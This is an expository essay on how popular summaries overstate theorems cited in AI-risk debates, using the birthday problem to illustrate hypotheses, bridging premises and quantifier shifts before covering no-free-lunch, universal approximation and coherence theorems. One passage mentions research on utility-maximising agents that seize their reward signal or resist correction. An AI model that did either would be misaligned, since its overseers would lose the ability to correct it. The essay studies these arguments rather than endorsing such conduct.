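# How summaries of AI risk theorems overstate what was proved

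## Theorems, their hypotheses and the claims drawn from them

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes appeal to mathematical theorems. Most of these theorems concern idealised agents, which either have perfectly orderly preferences or carry out the best possible plan for a given goal. The two most relevant groups are the coherence theorems, which concern agents whose choices cannot be described as maximising a single quantity, and the power-seeking theorems, which concern how often the best plan for a goal involves keeping options open.

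Writers who cite theorems about AI risk often claim more than anyone proved. An essay may report that mathematicians have shown that advanced AI will seek power, when they showed only that, under specific conditions, a certain kind of plan is best for most goals of a certain kind. A summary can overstate a theorem in this way even when the proof is correct. Understanding how requires knowing what the theorem commits its author to and what someone else must add before it applies to a real machine.

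### Theorems as conditionals

Most theorems have the form "if A, then B". Whoever proves one has not shown that B is true. They have shown that B is true wherever A is. A condition that a theorem requires before its conclusion follows is a *hypothesis* of the theorem. (Scientists also use the word for a guess awaiting a test, which is a different thing.)

In 1903, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* recounts, the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined pure mathematics as the class of propositions of the form "p implies q". He held that even 1 + 1 = 2 is a conditional when written out in full: if x is one thing and y is one thing, and x is not the same thing as y, then x and y are two. The ordinary equation leaves out the condition that x and y are different, but the conclusion depends on it. If one witness saw a man enter a building and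 another saw a man leave, they saw two men only if it was not the same man.

Some of a theorem's conditions are in the definitions of its terms, so a reader who wants to know what it requires needs to read those definitions as well as the listed conditions.

### The birthday theorem

A well-known result about birthdays shows both kinds of hypothesis and requires only multiplication. In *The Birthday Problem and the Birthday Person Problem*, da Silva, de Araújo and Barboza (2026) list their hypotheses before calculating anything: the year has 365 days, every day is equally likely, nobody has a birthday on 29 February, and birthdays are independent. Independence means that learning one person's birthday does not change the probabilities for anyone else's.

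Now take 23 people and ask for the chance that all their birthdays differ. The first person can have any birthday. The second has to avoid one day, which has probability 364/365; the third has to avoid two, which has probability 363/365; and so on down to the twenty-third, who has to avoid 22. Multiplying these together gives

365/365 × 364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365 ≈ 0.4927.

Among 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is 1 − 0.4927, or about 50.7%. Many people expect a much smaller number. Da Silva and colleagues explain the surprise by noting that 23 people form 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs, and a match in any one of them is enough.

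An author can put a theorem's hypotheses in its definitions, where readers may miss them. A textbook could define "a group of n people" as n independent draws from 365 equally likely dates, and then state the theorem as "a group of 23 people has a 50.7% chance of containing a shared birthday". The conditions are now part of the definition of "group", so a reader who takes the word in its everyday sense will believe that the theorem covers any 23 people. Words like "agent" and "rational" can hide hypotheses in the same way in theorems about decision-making.

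A popular version of the result is that "in a room of 23 people, someone probably shares your birthday." This is false, because fixing one person in advance leaves only 22 comparisons, one with each of the others. Each of the 22 has a different birthday from yours with probability 364/365, so the chance that at least one shares it is 1 − (364/365)^22, which da Silva and colleagues put at 5.857%. With 60 people in the room, it is only about 15%. A better-than-even chance requires 253 other people. This is also the number of pairs among 23 people, because in both cases it takes roughly that many comparisons to bring the probability to one half.

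The false version keeps every hypothesis but changes the conclusion from "some two people" to "you and someone else". The two are easy to confuse in conversation, and the second is more exciting to hear.

### When a hypothesis fails

Birthdays are spread unevenly over the year. Berresford (1980), in *The Uniformity Assumption in the Birthday Problem*, examined the 239,762 live births in New York State in 1977 and found that the busiest day, a Wednesday in July, had over 60% more births than the quietest, a Sunday in December. The assumption that all days are equally likely is wrong for a school class, whose members were mostly born in a single year.

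The birthday problem's conclusion does not require birthdays to be spread evenly over the year, because an uneven spread makes a match more likely. Munford (1977), in *A Note on the Uniformity Assumption in the Birthday Problem*, showed that 23 randomly chosen people have a better-than-even chance of a match whatever the distribution of birthdays, and Berresford gave a short version of the proof. The chance that everyone's birthday differs is a sum of products, one for each possible set of different days. If two days have unequal probabilities p and q, replacing both with their average does not change the products that contain neither day. The total of the products that contain just one of them depends on p + q, which also stays the same. Products that contain both have the factor pq, which increases because the product of two unequal numbers is smaller than the square of their average. Evening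 out any two days therefore makes a match less likely, so a perfectly even year gives the lowest chance of one.

The effect is small. An exact calculation for 23 people with 365 different probabilities would have had about 10^36 terms, so Berresford rounded the New York figures to ten values and used a computer to calculate the result. The chance of a match rose from 50.73% to 51.01%. With 22 people it was 47.83%, still below half. Nunnikhoven (1992), in *A Birthday Problem Solution for Nonuniform Birth Frequencies*, reached the same conclusion for the United States as a whole, where daily births range from 5% below average to 7% above.

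At a convention of twins, the hypothesis that all birthdays are equally likely may hold as well as it does anywhere, but the hypothesis of independence fails, because one twin's birthday tells you the other's. If 23 people at the convention include even one pair of twins, a match is almost certain. The figure of 50.7% is then far too low, although it is still true that two of them probably share a birthday. Other cases lower the chance of a match. If a teacher picks 23 pupils for a calendar photograph because no two have the same birthday, the chance is zero.

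The theorem remains true in all three cases (New York classrooms, twins and calendar photographs), but it doesn't apply to them because each fails one of its hypotheses. The conclusion may still be true in such a case, but this proof doesn't support it. Settling the question takes either a stronger theorem, such as Munford's result for uneven birthdays, or facts about the case.

### Bridging premises

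The birthday theorem is about draws from a set of 365 labels, not about people. Applying it to the colleagues in a particular office requires the further claim that their birthdays resemble such draws. This is a claim about the office, namely that the firm hired without regard to birthdays and that no two colleagues are twins.

Einstein (1921), in *Geometry and Experience*, gave the classic account of this step. In modern geometry "point" and "straight line" stand for anything that satisfies the axioms, so geometry by itself implies nothing about physical objects such as rulers and table tops. Einstein added one proposition, that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways Euclid's geometry allows for its bodies. Euclid's theorems then become predictions that observation can refute. Einstein's example of their failure is a rotating frame of reference, where relativity implies that measuring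 rods contract in such a way that rigid bodies no longer obey Euclid's rules. The added proposition is false in that case, although Euclid's proofs are still valid.

A *bridging premise* is an unproved claim that connects a theorem's mathematical objects to real systems. The evidence for such a premise may be overwhelming, but it is empirical, so the premise does not have the certainty of the proof.

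Demanding a perfect fit between the mathematics and the world would be too strict. The axioms of arithmetic require infinitely many numbers, yet people successfully use arithmetic to count the finitely many place settings at a dinner table. Sider's *Deductivism* raises this mismatch as a difficulty for the view that mathematics only ever tells us what follows from axioms. Einstein conceded that no real body is perfectly rigid, but thought the objection less serious than it looks, because a physicist can determine the state of a measuring rod precisely enough for the purpose. Anyone who applies a theorem should give the reader some reason to think that the mismatch is harmless, and Berresford's calculation is a good example of how to do so.

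Some theoretical work on AI openly states the premises that connect its theorems to the real world, so readers know which part of the argument to question. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) analyses how people and AI systems could come to agree, and models both as approximately, or at least aspirationally, Bayesian, meaning that they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. The paper concedes that one can reasonably challenge this assumption in practice, and that psychologists discredited it long ago as a description of people.

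*Why They Disagree* (2025) splits arguments about AI risk, whose premises are usually mixed together in live debate, into single premises. It labels each by kind (factual, causal, definitional or forecast) and by whether the speaker stated it or left it implicit. In one podcast interview it covers, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a perpetual motion machine. The paper lists as separate premises that perpetual motion is impossible and that permanent control is like perpetual motion. Physics strongly supports the first but gives no support to the second. Yampolskiy supports the second with other premises, including that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and his argument depends on those. An impossibility theorem used in the same way would also need other premises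 to connect it to the control of superintelligence.

### What counts as an overstated summary

An *overstated summary* is a sentence that credits a theorem with more than its hypotheses and conclusion support. One example is "mathematicians have proved that in a room of 23, someone probably shares your birthday". Another is "mathematicians have proved that 23 people at a twins' convention probably include a shared birthday". As the second example shows, a summary can be overstated even if its claim about the world is true, because the fault is in what it credits to the proof.

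Several other things resemble an overstated summary:

- A false theorem is a mathematical claim whose hypotheses can hold while its conclusion fails. "Twenty people suffice for a better-than-even chance" would be one, since under the standard hypotheses the chance with 20 people is about 41%.
- A proof error is a bad step in the argument, and the result may survive it. Suppose a student reasons that each of the 253 pairs fails to match with probability 364/365, and multiplies to get a 50.05% chance of a match. The pairs are not independent, because if Ann matches Bob and Bob matches Carol then Ann has to match Carol. The student's claim that the chance exceeds one half is correct, and the argument does not prove it.
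- A harmless simplification leaves out a condition whose absence will not mislead anyone in the cases they care about. "With 23 people it's about even odds that two share a birthday" ignores leap years and the summer peak in births. For an ordinary office that is fine.
- An openly labelled conjecture goes beyond what anyone has proved and admits it. A teacher might guess that birthdays in her school bunch so heavily that 22 pupils are enough. She has overstated nothing.

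Mathematicians have argued about conjecture in their own field. Jaffe and Quinn write in *Theoretical mathematics* that speculation has sometimes energised mathematics and sometimes inhibited it. They think the damage comes from failing to keep speculation distinct from proof, and they call that failure unethical. Their standard is strict but easy to meet, since a teacher only needs to say "I guess".

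Whether a simplification is harmless or overstates the result depends on how it is used. A summary that leaves out the independence assumption is harmless when applied to the office but seriously misleading when applied to twins. One reason summaries go wrong as they spread is that a sentence adequate for its first audience reaches people who have a different case in mind.

### Agents, utility and policies

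Theorems that matter for AI risk share a small vocabulary, mostly from decision theory, the study of choice. An *agent* is anything that chooses among options, and a *preference* is its ranking of one option above another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a chess program, which prefers winning to losing.

*Utility* is a number attached to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It does not have to measure pleasure, and the agent does not have to store it internally. Usually the agent can choose only a gamble over several outcomes, not the outcome itself. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

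Suppose an agent's utility equals its winnings in pounds, and it can bet £10 at even odds that some two people in a room of 23 share a birthday. The expected utility is 0.507 × 10 − 0.493 × 10, or about 0.15. Declining is worth 0, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the bet. The same bet on someone sharing the agent's *own* birthday is worth 0.059 × 10 − 0.941 × 10, or about −8.8, so the agent should refuse it, but anyone who had learned the theorem from the popular version would accept both bets.

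Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving scores. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state of an environment, where a state is one complete situation the agent can be in. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. For a cleaning robot in a small flat, a reward function might give 1 for being in the charging dock and 0 for being anywhere else. One policy is "From the kitchen go to the hall, from the hall go to the dock, then stay." It is *optimal* if no other policy would collect more reward in total or on average. Reward is collected in each state, whereas utility in decision theory can be assigned to an outcome as a whole.

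These definitions are exact, but real systems fit them loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* observes that in practice an actor can maximise utility only approximately, and still counts it as an agent. That is a sensible way to use the word, but applying a theorem about exact maximisers to such an actor requires a further premise that links the exact case to the approximate one. Applying a theorem about optimal policies to a program that training has merely made good at its task also requires a linking premise.

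### Why arguments about AI risk use theorems

The first people to reason about the risks of superintelligent AI had no such system to observe, so they looked for claims that would hold whatever its design. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, describes work in this style: papers on utility-maximising agents that modify themselves, seize control of their own reward signal or resist correction, along with theoretical arguments about how superintelligent AI might emerge and how people might contain it.

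A theorem suits this purpose well because it covers anything that satisfies its hypotheses, including things nobody has built. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), for example, presents limits on how far anyone can secure an AI system. It says they apply to present and future systems, including superintelligence, because the proofs do not depend on any particular architecture. The same passage restricts the limits to systems containing undesirable information that users must be kept from extracting through prompts. The theorems would cover any future system that fits this description and meets their other hypotheses. Whether a given system will fit it depends on what its builders put into it, which no proof can settle in advance.

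## Kinds of gap between a theorem and its summary

An overstated summary usually differs from its theorem at a particular word or condition. Finding that word or condition shows what someone would have to add to repair the argument. Eight kinds of difference, or *gaps*, recur in arguments about AI, and a reader can find each by asking a specific question.

- **A dropped hypothesis.** The summary omits a condition that the case at hand may fail. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the two-layer perceptron, a simple neural network, can represent only a narrow class of functions. As Hornik, Stinchcombe and White note in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989), they left open whether networks with more layers could do better. Citing them against all neural networks drops the words "two-layer". Test: does the case meet every condition, including those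 in the definitions?
- **A changed quantifier.** "Not all" becomes "none", or "most" becomes "this one". Almost all long strings of 0s and 1s are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can print it. It does not follow that the text file of a novel is incompressible, and ordinary software shrinks such files easily. The birthday slip from "some two people" to "you and someone else" is also of this kind. Test: do "every", "some" and "most" stand in the same places in both sentences?
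- **A technical word read in its ordinary sense.** *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) criticises explanations of machine learning that take a mathematical property of functions, such as smoothness, and name it "simplicity". The name suggests that preferring such functions is an application of Occam's razor, but the paper knows of no theorem connecting any such property to good prediction. Test: is the sentence still persuasive with the definition in place of the word?
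- **A sufficient condition read as necessary.** The theorem shows that A is enough for B, and someone concludes that without A there is no B. Every whole number ending in 0 is divisible by 5, but so is 15. Test: does the summary draw a conclusion about cases where the hypothesis fails?
- **Existence read as attainability.** Some six-digit code opens the safe, which is little help to a burglar. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) defines a classification task as expressible in a class of functions if some function in the class gets every input right, whether or not anyone could discover that function from data. Test: does the proof supply a method for finding the thing, and can anyone afford to run it?
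- **A limiting result read as a finite one.** The proportion of heads from a fair coin tends to one half as the tosses continue without end. That guarantees nothing about the next ten. Test: what number does the theorem give for this size?
- **An idealised object replaced by a real system.** A theorem may concern networks that calculate with exact real numbers, while a computer chip rounds them. A bridging premise has to cover the difference. Test: could anyone build the thing the theorem describes?
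- **A norm of rationality read as a prediction.** A norm is a standard for how an agent ought to reason or choose. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, treat Solomonoff induction as the ideal way to predict with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. No computer can run it, and the paper turns to separate, preliminary evidence for the claim that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Test: if a system behaved differently, would that refute the theorem, or only count against the system?

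### The no-free-lunch theorems

A machine-learning program uses cases it has seen to make predictions about cases it hasn't seen. The no-free-lunch theorems concern how well any such program can do without assumptions about the subject matter. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the best-known version for prediction.

A small case is easy to check by hand. Take three points, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and a function that assigns true (rain) or false (no rain) to each. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. A predictor sees the values for Monday and Tuesday and guesses Wednesday's. The table compares three predictors: "Repeat" guesses that Wednesday will be like Tuesday, "Reverse" guesses the opposite, and "Always rain" guesses rain regardless of the data.

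| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Repeat | Reverse | Always rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | rain | rain | right | wrong | right |
| rain | rain | dry | wrong | right | wrong |
| rain | dry | rain | wrong | right | right |
| rain | dry | dry | right | wrong | wrong |
| dry | rain | rain | right | wrong | right |
| dry | rain | dry | wrong | right | wrong |
| dry | dry | rain | wrong | right | right |
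| dry | dry | dry | right | wrong | wrong |

Each predictor is right in four of the eight rows, and no other predictor could do better. Suppose it rained on Monday and stayed dry on Tuesday. Only two of the eight functions fit, one with a wet Wednesday and one with a dry Wednesday, so either guess is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same is true for the other three possible combinations of Monday and Tuesday weather. If all eight functions are equally likely, every predictor has a 50% chance of being right about Wednesday, including one that guesses at random.

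Ebtekar and colleagues show that in general, with *n* points, *k* possible values and *m* points seen, exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data, and *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of them take any given value at any given unseen point. In the rainfall example, the two counts are 2 and 1.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) sets out the hypotheses: the score counts only unseen points, each guess is simply right or wrong, and every function has the same weight. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a counterpart for programs that search a finite set of options for the one with the lowest value. Averaged over every possible assignment of values to the options, any two programs do equally well if neither gets credit for trying the same option twice. On that average, a program that heads for higher values finds low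 ones as readily as one that heads for lower values.

### Learning in a structured world

Real weather tends to persist. Suppose that three wet days in a row and three dry days in a row each have probability 1/4, and the other six patterns have probability 1/12 each. "Repeat" is right in four rows of the table, whose probabilities now add to 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3. "Reverse" falls to 1/3, and "Always rain" stays at 1/2. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the eight functions are not equally likely.

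In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, cited no-free-lunch as proof that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, since no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which uses Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the odds of heads at M + 1 to N + 1, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads a probability of about two thirds. It starts with no knowledge of the bias and learns whatever bias the coin has. Someone who starts by treating every sequence of tosses as equally likely will still expect 50% after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule is more general, in any useful sense, than a rule that always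 gives heads 73%, although the two tie when averaged over all sequences.

Chollet's sentence changes the meaning of "problem". In the theorem, the word covers every possible function, and nearly all of those have no pattern to find. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data also lacks patterns. A random string has less than one chance in 500,000 of having a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Yet for most of the real datasets they tried, they used trained networks to compress the labels well below the size that random labels would need. This worked even when they used networks designed for images on tables of data with no spatial layout.

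Equal probability guarantees a tie between predictors, but a tie can also occur without it, so it is not enough to reply that the real world is uneven. If it always rains on Monday and Tuesday, and Wednesday is a coin toss, the distribution is far from uniform, but every predictor still scores 50% on Wednesday. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the general point that what matters is whether the algorithm suits the problems it meets. As evidence of such a fit, Goldblum and colleagues found that language models favour simple sequences even before training, so the networks are biased towards the kind of structure that real data has.

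Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the counting argument also applies to the evidence that the world is structured. That evidence comes from past experience, and predicting the next problem from past problems is itself a prediction task. They conclude that any learner has to begin with some bias that it did not learn from data. This is a sound point about ultimate justification, but it applies equally to all predictions. Someone who uses it to doubt that an AI system will cope with new problems also has to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow, and has no better grounds for predicting that AI will stay narrow.

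### The universal approximation theorem

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Training usually adjusts the weights by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges them in whatever direction reduces the error on a set of examples.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered networks with one layer of *N* units between input and output. Such a network computes

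G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N),

where σ is a continuous curve that levels off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and the α, y and θ are adjustable. Take any continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and any margin ε greater than zero. Cybenko's theorem guarantees that some network of this form stays within ε of f for every input. The function and the margin come first, and *N* may then be as large as they require.

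Cybenko's proof assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't produce any weights. Cybenko wrote that the paper had "focused only on existence" and suspected that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would need astronomical numbers of units.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how people argue from the theorem that, if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. The paper is sceptical of machine intelligence, but it agrees that the theorem rules out representational capacity as the bottleneck. It objects that the theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the weights.

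A single function is enough to separate the two claims. The *parity* of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Let s be the number of 1s, and let r(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a common choice of curve in modern networks. For strings of length three, the network

r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 2)

outputs 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3, which is correct every time. Continuing the pattern handles strings of length *n* with *n* units. A suitable network therefore exists, it is small, and anyone can write it down. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a slightly perturbed form of gradient descent, training networks with one layer of such units, will learn nothing meaningful about any parity function that depends on enough of the inputs.

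Summarising this as "gradient descent cannot train neural networks" would be just as wrong. Shoshani and Shamir point out that earlier proofs showed only that, for each algorithm, some parity function is hard to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves a similar limit for networks in general, but warns that it concerns the worst target and that most targets may be easy.

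Scarce data is a separate obstacle. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) considers the class of functions that networks approximate well, and measures error at the worst input. It proves that no algorithm that learns from sampled values can match the best networks' accuracy across that whole class.

An accurate summary can be one sentence long. For example, *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026), a paper on the shapes that networks can represent, states that it proves a suitable network exists but does not prove that gradient descent will consistently reach it.

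### Two gaps at once, and disputed gaps

Researchers sometimes overstate their own theorems. The abstract of Hornik's *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (1991) says that continuous mappings "can be learned", but the matching theorem proves only that approximating networks exist. "Learned" may have the statistical sense that Hornik and colleagues used in 1989, in which estimates of the weights converge on the right values as data accumulates. Most readers will miss that sense, and the theorem doesn't establish learning in that sense either. The 1989 paper also credits the practical successes of networks to universal approximation. That explanation is weak because sums of sine and cosine waves have the same property, as Cybenko mentions, so it can't be what sets networks apart.

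Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue from no-free-lunch that truly general AI is infeasible. They summarize the theorem as showing that no single algorithm works best for every problem. Concluding infeasibility from this requires changing the quantifier, since an algorithm can be very good at a great many problems without being the best at all of them. It also requires reading "problem" in its everyday sense rather than its technical one. They add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This may be a good argument, but it is about resources and does not depend on the theorem.

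Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had already debated the question in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that no-free-lunch constrains any finite system, but said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis also argued that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right, because Hassabis's claim describes an idealised machine.

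Readers can agree on all the mathematics and still dispute whether a summary has a gap. Wolpert's own summary of the no-free-lunch theorems was that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this depends on weighting all situations equally, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They would say instead that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds everywhere, and that one that also takes a set of candidate hypotheses as input can be the best relative to that set. Wolpert had already written in 2020 that the uniform weighting is only a tool for proving results, not a claim about which problems are likely. He argues that nobody can justify even *cross-validation* without some assumption about which problems arise. Cross-validation is the standard practice of testing candidate methods on held-back data and keeping the best, but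 keeping the worst would win just as often across all possible problems.

The disagreement is over the word "equivalent". Wolpert's summary is exact if the word means "equal when averaged over every possible problem", but it goes beyond the theorem if the word means "equally sensible to use". Wolpert does not seem to believe the stronger claim, since he finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose the reverse of cross-validation.

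## What the theorems on rational preference prove

A *coherence theorem*, in the sense now disputed, would state that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if its choices cannot be described as maximising expected utility. A strategy is *dominated* if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Seven results are often called coherence theorems. Four of them do not mention loss or domination, two concern losses that come from inconsistent beliefs, and one concerns dominated choices but assumes that the agent can score every outcome with a single number.

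### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these results in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Write A ≼ B if the agent finds B at least as good as A. If B ≼ A is also true, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B; if not, it strictly prefers B. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

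- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- **Continuity.** If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1. Some gamble between the worse and the better lottery is exactly as good as the middle one.
- **Independence.** For any C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of C to both sides does not change the ranking.

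An agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that A ≼ B exactly when the expected utility of A is no greater than that of B. A theorem showing that preferences that meet certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity is called a *representation theorem*. The definition of a lottery adds a further assumption, that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.

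The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states Independence in only one direction, from the preference between A and B to the preference between the mixtures. This is slightly too weak to guarantee a utility function. For example, an agent might want some chance of a prize but not care how big the chance is, so it is indifferent between a 1% chance and a 99% chance and prefers either to none. This agent satisfies the other three axioms and the one-way version of Independence, but no utility function fits its preferences, because any function that ranks the prize above nothing also ranks a 99% chance above a 1% chance.

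The encyclopedia uses three holidays to show where utilities come from. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1. By Continuity, the agent finds some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets a utility of 3/4. A lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam then has an expected utility of 3/8. By Independence, the agent finds this lottery just as good when the equivalent gamble replaces Bangkok, which leaves a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Every lottery over the three cities reduces to some chance of Cardiff in this way, and the agent prefers whichever chance is larger. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, as with a temperature scale, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would describe the same agent.

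The economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many people's preferences violate Independence. One of 100 tickets will be drawn. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But if the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer a 33 in 100 chance of $2,500 to a 34 in 100 chance of $2,400. Independence rules out this pair of preferences because the two choices differ only in what the 66 shared tickets pay. By the theorem, nobody who has both preferences can be described as maximising the expected utility of money. The proof involves no trades or losses, and the theorem does not address whether such a person will ever lose money because of these preferences.

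### The other results

Several of the remaining results concern *credences*, or degrees of belief expressed as numbers. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each acceptable given an agent's credences but together guarantee a loss. *Conditionalization* is the rule that when an agent learns E and nothing else, its new credence in any claim should equal its old credence in that claim given E.

| Result | Hypotheses | Conclusion | Loss or domination? |
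|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Probabilities are known; preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms | The preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility; the converse also holds | Neither |
| Savage | Preferences over all assignments of outcomes to states satisfy six axioms, including completeness and transitivity | One probability function, with a utility function, represents the preferences as maximising expected utility | Neither |
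| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two more axioms; every proposition divides into finer ones | Some probability function and some desirability function represent the preferences | Neither |
| Dutch book (credences) | The agent buys and sells bets at the prices its credences imply | A set of bets guaranteeing a loss exists if and only if the credences break the laws of probability | Loss, from beliefs |
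| Dutch book (updating) | As above, with a fixed plan for updating and restrictions on the evidence that might arrive | Bets over time that guarantee a loss exist if and only if the plan departs from conditionalization | Loss, from beliefs |
| Cox | Degrees of belief are numbers, respect logic and combine by well-behaved rules | The numbers can be rescaled into probabilities | Neither |
| Wald | States, observations and actions are finite in number; each action has a numerical loss in each state; random choice is allowed | A rule for acting is undominated if and only if it minimises expected loss for some probabilities, all above zero | Domination |

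The statistician Leonard Savage removed the assumption that the agent knows the probabilities. In his 1954 theorem, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and the agent's preferences among acts determine its probabilities and utilities. Apart from completeness and transitivity, the axioms require that the agent ignore states in which two acts have the same outcome when comparing them, that its ranking of outcomes not depend on the state, and that the size of a prize not affect which event it would rather bet on. The agent must also prefer some outcome to another, and the world must contain events of arbitrarily small probability.

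Because of this last condition, Savage's axioms are sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. An agent whose world consists of one coin toss, and that values only its winnings in pounds, can maximise expected utility and still violate the condition, since no possible event in that world has a probability below one half. Savage's definition of an act is also demanding. It requires the agent to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one that gives a "miserable wet stroll" whether or not it rains.

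The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids such impossible acts by making propositions the objects of preference, so an agent can prefer "I take an umbrella" to "it rains". The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theory's representation theorem in the 1960s. The theorem has two extra axioms. *Averaging* requires that, when P and Q are incompatible, "P or Q" rank no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse. *Impartiality* in effect lets one tell from preferences whether two propositions are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that Impartiality "is there because we need it". Even with it, two probability functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two events is more likely.

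### Losing bets

The Dutch book results do concern loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has a credence of 0.51 that a claim is true and 0.51 that it is false. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and another 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Together the bets cost $1.02 and return exactly $1, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not the claim is true. The converse is also a theorem. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* explains how expected values can be used to show that credences that obey the laws of probability are safe from any set of bets that guarantees a loss.

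For updating, the bets have to come at different times. Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008) gives an example with a guaranteed loss of two cents. An agent has a credence of 0.2 that it will rain and a credence of 0.5 that the home team will win if it rains, but plans to raise its credence in a home win to 0.6 if it sees rain. A bookmaker sells the agent a bet for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if it rains. The bookmaker also buys a bet from the agent for 50 cents that pays $1 if the home team wins, with the 50 cents returned if the day is dry. If the day is dry, the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the first bet. If it rains, the agent gains 8 cents on the first bet, then pays 60 cents to buy back the bet it sold for 50, so it loses 2 cents overall, whoever wins.

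Neither set of credences in this example is faulty on its own. The philosopher Ian Hacking noted in 1967 that if an agent's new credences obey the laws of probability, no set of bets based on those credences alone can guarantee a loss, however the agent arrived at them. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, adds that the updating theorems need non-trivial assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire.

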